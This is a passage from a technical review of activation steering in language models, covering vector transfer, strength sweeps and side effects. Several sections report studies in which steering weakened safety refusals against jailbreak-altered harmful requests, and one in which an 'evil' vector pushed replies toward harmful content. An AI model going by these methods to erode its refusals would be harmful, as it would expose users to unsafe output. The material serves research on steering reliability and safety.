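Steering vectors are often used with prompts that their makers never tried. To test how well a vector works when the prompt changes, Tan and colleagues wrote five versions of each set. One used a neutral system prompt. The other four stated the trait or its opposite, either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message, for example "You believe you are being watched by humans." The researchers then extracted a vector under one version and applied it under another.

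Comparing the two slopes directly can mislead. Suppose a patience vector has a steerability of 1.0 under the prompt that produced it and 0.6 under a new prompt. The vector may have transferred badly, or the new prompt may make patience hard to change with any vector. To separate these possibilities, Tan and colleagues extracted a second vector under the new prompt and divided:

relative steerability = steerability of the old vector under the new prompt / steerability of the new vector under the new prompt

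If the new vector scores 0.8 and the old one scores 0.6, relative steerability is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The old vector is three quarters as effective as the new one, and the rest of the drop comes from the prompt. The comparison is fair only if both vectors have the same length, so Tan and colleagues rescaled them. They also excluded cases in which the new vector scored below 0.25, because dividing by a number near zero turns noise into large ratios.

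Behaviours that were easier to steer under the original prompt also tended to be easier to steer under the changed prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. A vector that works under one prompt is therefore a reasonable candidate for another. However, the slopes tended to be lower under the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen, and the drop was much larger for some behaviours than for others. A rank correlation can miss such drops, because it would still be 1 if every slope halved.

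Transfer was worse where the *unsteered* model behaved differently under the two prompts. The correlation between that difference and relative steerability was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, which is too weak to predict how well a particular trait will transfer. The pattern still matters in practice, because people mostly steer to get behaviour that the model doesn't show on its own. For example, a game studio might extract and test a vector for sullenness under a neutral prompt, then use it under a system prompt about a bitter old innkeeper. The more that system prompt changes the unsteered model's behaviour, the less the studio can rely on its earlier test.

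The studio would do better to extract the vector under the innkeeper's prompt. Tan and colleagues found that vectors from two prompts were less similar in direction the more the unsteered behaviour under those prompts differed. This correlation was much stronger, at −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen.

### When paraphrasing did no harm

There is also evidence that steering can work almost as well when the wording changes. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, asked models whether syllogisms were valid. Models, like people, tend to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. To make the steering vector, the researchers subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for right answers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the best steering strength raised accuracy from 58% to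 74% and reduced the influence of believability from 44 percentage points to 6.

They then kept the vector and replaced the instructions at random with others that GPT-4.5 had written, either by paraphrasing the original or by inferring the task from a few examples. The best steering strength changed somewhat, but steering was about as effective overall as before, and other models showed a similar pattern.

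This doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues, because they instructed the model to have the trait or not to have it, whereas a paraphrase changes only the wording of a request. The task is also much narrower than controlling a persona. The model only has to choose the correct one of two labels for each syllogism, and accuracy over thousands of arguments is a natural measure of success. A patient reply can take many forms and runs to hundreds of tokens. The result makes it plausible that rewording alone won't stop a persona vector from working, but a developer still has to check.

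Without worked examples in the prompt, two of the eight models gained nothing from steering at any fixed strength. In Llama 3.2 3B, Valentino and colleagues found that this was because steering one way improved accuracy on valid arguments and steering the other way improved it on invalid ones, so the effects cancelled out. When they chose the sign for each input by comparing its activations with those of stored examples, accuracy rose from 78% to 93%. *IDEEA* (2026) proposes another input-dependent method and likewise describes using one direction for all inputs as a central limitation of ordinary steering.

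### Changing the prompts that produce the vector

Prompt wording also matters when extracting a steering vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways to build the example prompts for 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7b-Chat. They varied whether the prompt already contained the answer, whether it began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples. Only seven of the eight possible combinations are usable, because a prompt with none of the three features doesn't contrast showing the behaviour with avoiding it.

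They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, so some pairs were nearly perpendicular. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that reports the experiments more fully, gives a simple reason for part of this variation. If the prompt already contains the answer, the activations are recorded when the model is about to write whatever follows it, whereas without the answer they are recorded while the model is still selecting one.

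No prompt type was clearly better. All seven shifted the average score in the right direction, but each moved between 29% and 43% of inputs the wrong way. The share of these anti-steerable inputs varied much more by behaviour, from 3% to 50%. Braun and colleagues count an input as anti-steerable if its score falls at strength 1, while Tan and colleagues used the slope. Behaviours that responded well to one type of vector usually responded well to the others.

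On individual inputs, however, whether a vector worked was often only weakly related to whether a vector extracted with another type of prompt did, and for some pairs of prompt types the relationship was negative. Two patience vectors can therefore have the same average effect but fail on different students. If a developer extracts a vector again with improved prompts, the old list of problem inputs is out of date.

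Changing the extraction prompts can also have little effect. *PERSONA* (2026) extracted persona vectors for Llama 3 8B from prompts written by several language models, including small open ones, and the vectors remained effective whichever model wrote the prompts. The form of the prompt seems to matter more. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares vectors extracted from prompts that brought out a trait through a description, a dialogue or a narration. The cosine similarities between these vectors were below 0.5. The table gives the average steering effect in Apertus-8B, an open model, for each combination of extraction and test.

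| Vector extracted from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on narrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 25.9 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| Dialogues | 12.7 | 18.6 | 5.3 |
| Narrations | 23.0 | 11.1 | 21.3 |
| All three combined | 21.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

On each kind of test prompt, the vector extracted from that kind did best, and combining the three never beat it. A vector from dialogues lost more than two thirds of its effect when tested on narrations. Braun and colleagues could not have seen this, because they tested all their vectors in a single format. These results favor extracting a tutor's vector from conversations with students rather than from descriptions of a patient teacher. The effects again varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the average in every cell of the table.

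### Two geometric signs of reliability

Braun and colleagues found two measurements of a model's activations that help predict whether a steering vector will be reliable, which could reduce the need for testing.

The first is how well the examples agree on a direction. For each pair of examples, picture an arrow on a sheet of paper from the activations without the trait to the activations with it. The steering vector is the average of these arrows. Suppose four pairs give the arrows

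(5, 0), (5, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3)

All four are 5 units long and point roughly to the right. Their average is (4.5, 0), and their cosine similarities with it are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8. Now suppose that the arrows are

(5, 0), (5, 0), (−3, 4), (−3, −4)

These are just as long, but two of them point backwards. Their average is only (1, 0), and their similarities to it are 1, 1, −0.6 and −0.6. Adding this vector pushes inputs like the first two toward the trait and inputs like the last two away from it. A developer who looked only at the vector would see it point right in both cases.

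The second average is short because the arrows partly cancel. A quick way to check for this is to divide the average length of the individual arrows by the length of the steering vector. The ratio is 1 if all the arrows point the same way. Here it is 5/4.5, or about 1.1, for the first group and 5 for the second. In Braun's data, it was around 2 for the behaviours that responded best and above 4 for those that responded worst. The lengths of the arrows varied about as much for behaviours that responded well as for those that responded badly. The main problem was therefore that the arrows pointed in different directions, not that different inputs needed different strengths.

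The second measurement is how well the vector separates the two groups of examples. Draw a line through the average of the examples with the trait and the average of those without it, and move every example to the nearest point on that line. Then mark the two averages as 1 and −1. The separation is

d′ = distance between the averages / typical standard deviation within a group

If both groups have a standard deviation of 0.25, d′ is 2/0.25 = 8, and the groups form two tight clumps far apart. Steering at strength 1 moves every point two units along the line, which takes a point from the clump without the trait into the clump with it. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Some examples without the trait then lie further along the line than most examples with it, so a two-unit move is a poor guide to what the model will do.

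Across the 36 behaviours, better agreement and better separation both went with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Braun calls this only a correlation, since all of these could result from the model having one coherent direction for the behaviour. In the same thesis, extraction prompts with an instruction produced arrows that agreed much better, and for most behaviours ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500, but the resulting vectors steered no more reliably than the rest. Agreement seems useful for comparing behaviours under one kind of prompt, but a developer can't make a trait more steerable just by writing prompts whose arrows agree better.

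Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between separation and success across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because they measured the distance between the group averages without dividing it by the spread within each group. In the example above, that distance is 2 for both vectors, although only one of them works well. They also judged success by the average trait score rather than by how many inputs moved in the right direction.

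Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*. They steered single attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens, and looked for vectors that separated the examples well but steered backwards. They found such vectors in all 15 combinations of three newer models and five concepts. In Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, one vector ranked a wealth-seeking answer above a non-wealth-seeking one 97% of the time, yet wealth-seeking fell steadily as the steering strength increased. This was the average effect, so it is a different failure from having a minority of inputs that are anti-steerable.

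Torop and colleagues searched for the most extreme cases, so their result doesn't show how common such vectors are. It does show that a vector can detect a trait very well and still have the wrong sign for producing it. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports something similar for the ordinary difference of means, which had the wrong sign at most layers on three of four tasks.

A backwards vector is easy to fix by reversing its sign, once someone notices the problem. Torop and colleagues steered one head and recorded whether later heads moved towards the trait or away from it. This test identified the correct sign for 82% of the vectors they tried. Reversing the suspect vectors improved open-ended replies in 27 of 30 comparisons, sometimes slightly and in one case by 138%. A developer with only one vector can try a small positive and a small negative strength on held-out messages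 and compare the replies.

### Which traits respond to steering

Extracting a vector may not be worthwhile for some traits. The effect of steering varied widely across Bas and Novak's five groups of behaviour. Steering scored 71.3 out of 100 on undesirable behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, slightly above the 69.4 for prompting. On character types such as pirates and vegan advocates, it scored 67.1, far below prompting's 88.7. Within the groups, steering raised hallucination by over 60 points more than prompting did, but scored 40 to 60 points lower than prompting at playing a doctor or Marie Curie. Among the style rules, steering produced double spacing well but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

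The ranking of the groups is less certain than it looks from these scores. Personality traits had the best steering score in the comparison with prompting, but when Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, character types and style rules peaked highest. Public figures did worst both times, so Bas and Novak's explanation that steering can't supply knowledge is better supported than any claim about which group responds best.

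A low score after steering doesn't distinguish a trait that the vector failed to move from one that was never strong, and a high score may owe nothing to the vector. Zeng and colleagues dealt with this by first measuring the unsteered model. In their audit of 53 traits, a judge scored replies from 0 to 100, and they sorted the traits by the unsteered score and by the gain at a strength of 2.5:

- A *natural* trait scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points.
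- A *steerable* trait scores below 70 without steering and gains at least 10.
- An *intractable* trait scores below 70 and hardly gains, or the model refuses to write the examples that the recipe needs.

| Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural | steerable | intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural | steerable | intractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| General style and personality (19) | 3 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
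| Primary-school teaching (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Work as an agent (9) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The second row has only 18 traits for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write examples for "evil". The labels are rough, since moving the threshold for the gain from 10 to 5 or 15 changes up to ten of them in each model. The gain is also an average over several layers, so a trait that responds at only one layer can look intractable. gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, including for its own replies. Its scores did follow a similar pattern to GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits in a third model.

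Despite those reservations, the pattern can help someone choose a method. Training has already made the models helpful and considerate, and steering mostly brings out what training discouraged. The largest gains in Qwen3-8B were for exaggeration, rudeness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and enmeshment (the loss of boundaries between therapist and patient). A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged which clinician traits were desirable, and the judgments matched the models' defaults on 16 of 17. Patience was natural in both models, so the school's developer would probably gain little from a patience vector. A playfulness vector would have more room to change the model's behavior, since playfulness was the only teaching trait that was steerable in both.

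The two models differ most in the row for general style and personality. In this group of traits, the average gain was 11 points in gpt-oss-20b and 21 in Qwen3-8B. This difference can still be consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability depends mostly on the behaviour, because their finding concerned the order of the behaviours. If one model responds less to everything, fewer traits will pass a fixed threshold even when the order stays the same. The newer model, gpt-oss-20b, also shows more of the traits by default, which leaves less to gain.

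A developer can get most of this information without building a vector. Zeng and colleagues scored unsteered replies to 20 to 40 prompts and predicted each trait's label from that score alone, treating a trait as intractable only if the model refused to write the examples. The prediction matched the full search for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Most errors only wasted computing time on a trait that turned out to be natural. The shortcut would have skipped a trait that steering could strengthen in only one case, optimism in gpt-oss-20b, which was barely over the threshold.

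A trait that resists steering may still respond to a vector from another model. Zeng and colleagues extracted an "evil" vector from a version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned to be amoral and added it to the original model. The average evil score rose to 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation for that average can't exceed about 48.6, a limit reached only if every reply scores either 0 or 100. The vector must therefore have made many replies almost completely evil and had almost no effect on many others. In some of the replies it barely affected, the model's written reasoning began to move towards harmful content and then returned to its safety policy.

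## Setting the steering strength and checking side effects

Suppose the school's developer builds a vector to make the tutor more playful and must then choose the steering strength. If the strength is too low, the tutor stays solemn in solemn conversations, and if it is too high, the tutor writes incoherently. Even a sensible strength can have unintended effects, such as changing how well the tutor supports its claims or which requests it refuses.

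### Too weak and too strong

How much strength a vector needs depends on what else is in the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put up to 128 example exchanges that showed a persona, such as a narcissist, into the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B and steered the model at the same time. The examples and the vector simply added up when expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the persona's answer divided by the probability of the other answer. In simplified form,

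log-odds = default + effect of the context + a × steering strength

where a is how strongly the model responds to the vector. Predictions from the full formula had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average behaviour at strengths left out of the fitting.

Suppose a is 2 and the default is 0. In a neutral conversation, a strength of 1 gives log-odds of 2, and the tutor picks the playful answer 88% of the time. If a solemn conversation adds −4 to the log-odds, the same strength gives log-odds of −2, and the tutor picks the playful answer 12% of the time. The developer then needs a strength of 3 to get back to 88%. In the experiments, enough examples of a persona made the model give that persona's answers almost every time, whatever the steering strength.

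The change can also be sudden. In the solemn conversation, raising the strength from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 2% to 12%, but raising it from 1 to 3 increases the probability to 88%. A developer who sees little effect at first should therefore increase the strength in small steps. The formula describes averages over yes-or-no questions, and it stopped working at very large strengths.

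*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) examines what happens at those strengths. Before a model uses its activations, it rescales them to a standard size. With the vector (3, 1) from the earlier example and a strength of 100, activations of (1, 1) become (301, 101), and activations of (−5, 4) become (295, 104). Rescaled to a length of 1, these are about (0.95, 0.32) and (0.94, 0.33), so the rest of the model receives almost the same input from two very different prompts. With a joy vector at a strength of 200, the most probable next words included "ecstatic" and "laughter".

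Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model, that the error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of the steering strength when the strength is near zero, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the damage. The trait itself follows an S-shaped curve as the strength increases. Eleven real language models mostly behaved this way. There is usually a range of strengths where the trait is clear and the damage is still small, but the theory predicts that this range differs from prompt to prompt. A developer should therefore look for it on a varied set of messages, including some that discourage the trait.

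### Sweeping the strength

The usual search is a sweep. The developer runs the same messages at a series of strengths, and a judge scores every reply for the trait and for quality. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark of 500 concepts, tried 14 strengths and combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of the scores is low. For a trait score T and a quality score Q, it is

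harmonic mean = 2TQ / (T + Q)

Here is an invented sweep for the playfulness vector, with both scores from 0 to 100.

| Strength | Playfulness | Coherence | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 95 | 57.5 | 33.0 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 94 | 62.0 | 45.5 |
| 1 | 56 | 92 | 74.0 | 69.6 |
| 1.5 | 76 | 84 | 80.0 | 79.8 |
| 2 | 98 | 64 | 81.0 | 77.4 |
| 2.5 | 99 | 35 | 67.0 | 51.7 |
| 3 | 80 | 12 | 46.0 | 20.9 |

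At a strength of 2, the harmonic mean is 2 × 98 × 64 / (98 + 64), or about 77.4. The ordinary mean is highest at this strength, although the tutor is already hard to follow, but the harmonic mean is highest at 1.5. Playfulness falls in the last row because broken text is no longer playful. Wu and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they steered earlier layers.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used a third rule and chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90% of the coherence of a well-behaved, unsteered model. For the tutor, the minimum is 85.5 (90% of 95), which rules out every strength above 1 and gives a different answer from the first two rules. This rule seems better for a school than the harmonic mean, which favours losing 8 points of coherence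 to gain 20 points of playfulness, a trade that may not be worthwhile if it confuses pupils.

Thresholds are less convenient for comparing methods. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) applied them to AxBench, where judges rate replies from 0 to 2. When the threshold for fluency and relevance to the instruction was set above 1.2, scores fell sharply, most of all for the methods with the strongest effects. At 1.7, every concept had at least one method that failed. A threshold is still useful to a developer with one vector, because it can show that no useful strength passes.

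The order of the calculations also affects the result. Suppose one reply scores 100 for playfulness and 20 for coherence, and another scores 20 and 100. Averaging first gives 60 on both scales and a harmonic mean of 60. Calculating the harmonic mean for each reply first gives 33, which better reflects that neither reply was both playful and coherent. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) combines its three ratings for each reply in this way before averaging. The table above uses averages instead to keep the arithmetic short.

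The highest of many noisy scores is also probably too high, partly by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore chose the strength on half of their instructions and reported the score on the other half. The developer should do the same and add columns for anything else that must not change. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a suite of tests for steering methods, compares the steered model at each strength with the unsteered model on the same prompts, measuring language quality, general abilities, and safety and reliability.

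### Text can break before benchmarks show it

The developer also needs separate sweeps for amplifying and suppressing a trait. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six traits, including evil, humour and passion. They amplified a trait by adding its vector under a neutral system prompt, and suppressed it by subtracting the vector under a prompt that asked for the trait. Coherence fell in both cases, but it fell at lower strengths and more steeply when they amplified a trait.

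They think this is because amplification pushed the models towards text that is unusual for them. If so, the risk depends on how unusual the text is for the model, not on the sign of the steering strength. Chat models don't normally show any of the six traits so strongly. They do show patience by default, so subtracting its vector may well be riskier than adding it.

Standard benchmarks mostly failed to detect the damage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths that made the replies incoherent. One likely reason is that MMLU answers are single letters, so the test barely measures whether a model can write coherent sentences. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower strengths. In Qwen, perplexity, a measure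 of how surprising the text is to the unsteered model, worsened about equally in both steering directions, while coherence worsened more in one direction than the other.

A fall in a benchmark score is still a useful warning. Herbster and colleagues found that constant steering reduced general abilities more than two methods that left some tokens unsteered, and that it made models repeat themselves within and across replies. But a stable score is poor evidence that replies are readable, so the replies themselves need scoring too. Those scores depend on the judge's criteria. Herbster and colleagues' judge rated coherence by fluency, structure and grammar, while Izawa and colleagues' judge also penalised confusion and made-up information, so a fluent reply full of invented facts could score well only with the first judge.

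### Steering a few attention heads

Steering usually changes the running total of all earlier layers' outputs. Izawa and colleagues suspected that a vector taken from this total carries a lot of unrelated information, and that adding the vector back amplifies this noise. They therefore looked for where the trait first appears in the model.

The direction of the persona vector changed abruptly at the attention step of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, then stayed about the same until the last layer. In each of these layers, the same three attention heads were among the largest contributors to the vector for all six traits. Izawa and colleagues call them *style modulation heads*. When they switched off these heads in Qwen, along with similar ones in two other layers, the model largely stopped showing a trait that it was told to show in its system prompt, while its coherence and MMLU scores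 held steady.

They then compared steering the heads with steering elsewhere. For each place, they found the highest trait score at every level of coherence from 80 upwards and averaged these scores. For humour in Qwen, the average was 17.8 for the usual method, 28.9 for steering the layer's whole attention output and 60.7 for steering only the three heads. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were attempts to amplify evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

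These large gains suggest that much of the damage from ordinary steering is avoidable. Finding the heads may take more work in other models, though, because several layers contained such heads in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B. When the trait was a harmful one, ordinary steering also sometimes did less harm to MMLU and IFEval scores than steering the heads did.

### Behaviours close to the intended one

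Coherent replies can still show the wrong behaviour. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use the word *specificity* for how far steering changes only what it should, and divide it into three parts:

- *General specificity* means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
- *Control specificity* means that behaviours closely related to the target stay the same.
- *Robust specificity* means that those related behaviours also stay the same when the inputs change.

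Goyal and Daumé tested steering on overrefusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried five steering methods to make four small models answer such requests while still refusing harmful ones. The training examples included refusals of harmful requests, which should have helped the vectors preserve those refusals.

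The table gives the results for the difference of means, before and after steering. The first pair of columns shows the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered. The other pairs show safety scores out of 100 on harmful requests, first in plain form and then with added text meant to bypass the model's safeguards.

| Model | Answered, before | after | Safety, plain, before | after | Safety, altered, before | after |
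|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84 | 92 | 97 | 93 | 55 | 27 |
| Qwen 7B | 84 | 94 | 88 | 86 | 60 | 44 |
| Llama 3B | 68 | 100 | 95 | 87 | 92 | 77 |
| Gemma 2B | 63 | 81 | 92 | 96 | 60 | 44 |

Steering had the intended effect, and safety on plain requests changed fairly little. General abilities were also mostly preserved, although one method cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. But safety on the altered requests fell in every model, and it also fell with the other four methods. Llama 8B lost about half of its already modest safety score on the altered requests, while a developer who tested only plain requests would have seen a drop of just 4 points.

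Goyal and Daumé found that harmful requests with the added text produced activations close to those of harmless requests, which likely explains the failure. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore has a similar effect on disguised harmful ones. They had also chosen the steering strength using unaltered requests, so their selection did not penalize this failure. Adding altered requests to that step might help, but they caution that the result may not carry over to new kinds of alteration.

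The same division works for a persona. For the playful tutor, general specificity would include getting sums right, and control specificity would include taking an upset student seriously. To test robust specificity, the developer could have the student joke to hide being upset, which a playful tutor might handle badly. Related traits can be hard to separate even in simple cases. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model for sadness also affected anger.

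### Changes in argument and tone

Steering also affects how the model argues. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters for 11 behaviours, such as conscientiousness and a preference for immediate rewards. An LLM judge compared steered and unsteered replies on 15 features of the writing, from formality to contradiction. Of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and feature, 424 showed a statistically significant change.

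Some changes were consistent. Ambiguity increased significantly in 94% of the tests, contradiction in 91% and the use of metaphor in 76%, although all three remained fairly rare. Repetition increased in 61%. Other features increased in some tests and decreased in others. Replies became less formal in 46% of the tests and more formal in 30%, and claims had less supporting evidence in 49% and more in 33%. Reasoning tended to become deeper in Qwen and shallower in Llama and Gemma.

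The tests combined steering settings that strengthened the traits with an equal number that weakened them, so the traits themselves are unlikely to have caused the rise in ambiguity and contradiction. The rise looks more like general damage from pushing the activations away from their usual values. Perplexity again tracked these features poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.38 with any of them. The judge's scores are rough, though, because its agreement with a human annotator was only moderate for 12 of the 15 features. A significant result can also reflect a small change.

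For the tutor, contradictions and missing evidence matter more than metaphors, because a playful explanation that contradicts itself is worse than a dull one. The developer can have a judge score a few such features on the replies from the sweep, which takes little extra work because the replies already exist.

Adarsh and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by adding a second vector for the affected feature. They tested this on six features, using only replies in which steering had moved the score from one end of the scale to the other. The second vector restored the original score in 78% of cases, and the model's preference for the steered answer persisted in about 93%. Removing excess depth of reasoning worked 96% of the time, but restoring lost depth worked only 63% of the time, and repetition was the hardest to fix, at 48%. People read 484 of the successful repairs and found 16%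 repetitive and 4% nonsensical. Adding a second vector can therefore help, but it also causes new problems, and lowering the steering strength is a simpler first step.

### Effects on refusal

Steering a model towards a trait with no obvious link to safety can also change how often it refuses harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters for traits such as openness and sycophancy, then measured how often they complied with harmful requests. On plain requests, steering usually changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. When the prompts were also designed to get round the model's refusals, steering raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait.

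A trait's meaning did not reliably predict its effect on refusals. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally weakened refusals, as one might expect of a more agreeable model, but a vector for willingness to coordinate with other AI systems strengthened them for no obvious reason.

Li and colleagues propose a geometric explanation, in which a trait vector makes the model refuse more if the vector points partly along a refusal direction and less if it points partly against it. The refusal direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests.

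Suppose that the first of two activation numbers rises with playfulness and the second with refusal. The refusal direction is then r = (0, 1). If the playfulness vector is v = (3, −1), its cosine similarity with r is −1/√10, or about −0.32. At a strength of 1, steering makes the tutor more playful but also moves it one unit away from refusing. The developer can subtract the overlap:

v − (v · r)r = (3, −1) + (0, 1) = (3, 0)

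The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. In five of the six models, the similarity between a trait vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering affected compliance under one kind of altered prompt, but in the smallest model it explained almost none. Subtracting the overlap reduced the average effect of steering in every model, but only by 11% to 25%, which suggests that the overlap is part of the cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve more than one direction, or that later layers may recreate the part that was removed.

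Steering can also make a model refuse too often. In the Qwen models, a vector that pointed along the refusal direction made them refuse many more harmless requests, and one that pointed the other way made them refuse fewer. A tutor that refuses too readily might decline to explain how explosives changed mining, while one that refuses too rarely might explain too much. Calculating the vector's similarity to the refusal direction can show in advance which error is more likely. But since subtracting the overlap between them leaves most of the effect in place, the developer still has to count refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, with and without the vector, at the strength the tutor will use.

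## Testing on new topics and tasks, combined traits and new model versions

The school's developer chose a strength of 1 for the playfulness vector by testing it on short science questions, but pupils will also ask about history, hand in written answers for marking and want explanations in numbered steps. The school may later want a tutor that is brief as well as playful, and the developer will eventually have to move the tutor to a newer model. The vector may work less well after any of these changes.

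### Separating topic, task and format

A steering vector captures the form that a trait takes in the example replies used to build it. If those replies answer science questions, playfulness may consist mostly of silly comparisons and exclamation marks. Steering towards silly comparisons does little to make a tutor playful when it has to give a mark and two corrections. A new task also produces different activations before any steering, so adding the same vector can affect the later layers differently.

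To find out which change causes a problem, the developer can vary topic, task and format one at a time, and then all together. The scores in this example are invented.

| Topic | Task | Format | Unsteered | Steered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Explain | Paragraphs | 20 | 56 | 36 |
| History | Explain | Paragraphs | 22 | 54 | 32 |
| Science | Mark an answer | Paragraphs | 10 | 24 | 14 |
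| Science | Explain | Numbered steps | 15 | 43 | 28 |
| History | Mark an answer | Numbered steps | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The new topic reduces the gain by 4 points, the new format by 8 and the new task by 22. If these losses were additive, the gain in the last row would be 36 − 34 = 2, close to the 4 in the table. A developer who tested only the first and last rows would know that the vector fails but not that marking is the main cause. The gain has to be measured against the unsteered scores because the tutor is less playful when it marks work, even without the vector.

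As with a changed prompt, the developer can then extract a second vector from replies that mark answers. This helps show whether the first vector transferred badly or the model is hard to steer into joking about marks with any vector.

### Vectors from multiple-choice questions

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, changed topic, wording and format at once. They extracted vectors for nine behaviours, including the Big Five traits and political bias, from the same collection of multiple-choice questions that Tan and colleagues used. Another model then wrote 540 new questions meant to resemble real use. For each behaviour, 30 questions offered two options and 30 were open-ended, such as whether leaders in a crisis should centralise decisions or rely on their teams.

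On held-out questions from the original collection, the vectors worked up to a strength of about 2 in Llama 3 8B and 6 in Llama 3 70B. On the new questions, Hao and colleagues saw no obvious difference in either model, and at most a faint upward trend between strengths of −2 and 2. The vectors had no clear effect even on the questions that offered two options, which are closer to multiple choice. Collecting more examples is unlikely to solve this, since results on the original questions stopped improving at around 100 examples.

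The study is too small and too coarse to show that steering vectors fail on new text in general. Its main results average all nine behaviours, so a vector that worked could cancel out one that had the opposite effect. Llama 3 70B scored the replies, including its own, and nobody compared its scores with human ratings. The overall score was the behaviour score multiplied by the coherence score, which can hide a real effect. If steering raises behaviour from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers coherence from 0.9 to 0.75, the overall score stays at 0.45.

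The vectors also came from activations at a single answer letter, whereas the persona-vector method averages activations over whole replies. The result is therefore a good reason not to use a vector from a multiple-choice test in conversation, but weaker evidence against persona vectors.

### How much the topic matters on its own

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of topic, though mainly for personas produced by fine-tuning. The researchers trained five models on sycophantic or unsafe answers about one topic, then counted how often the same persona appeared on other topics. Models that learned sycophancy from legal questions were about as sycophantic on finance, security and sport as on law, but unsafe advice carried over less completely.

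Across models and training settings, the rates on two topics approximately followed

probit(rate on new topic) = a + b × probit(rate on training topic)

The probit converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a is −0.5 and b is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe advice in 50% of its medical answers will give it in about 31% of its answers on home repairs, because the probit of 31% is about −0.5. If the medical rate is 84%, the home repair rate will be about 50%. For sycophancy, a was close to 0 and b was close to 1, which makes the two rates nearly equal.

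A developer with several fine-tuned versions of a tutor could fit this line on a few of them and estimate the rates for the rest. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the rates for a model they had left out of the fit, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe advice. They also steered one model towards unsafe advice, and it gave the most when they steered at a middle layer, both on medical questions and on other topics.

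### From general questions to summaries and emails

A change of task seems to do more harm. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested this with the persona-vector recipe in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They built 36 vectors for writing preferences, such as a formal tone, emojis and rhyme, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built them from example replies to general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping average coherence at 75 or above.

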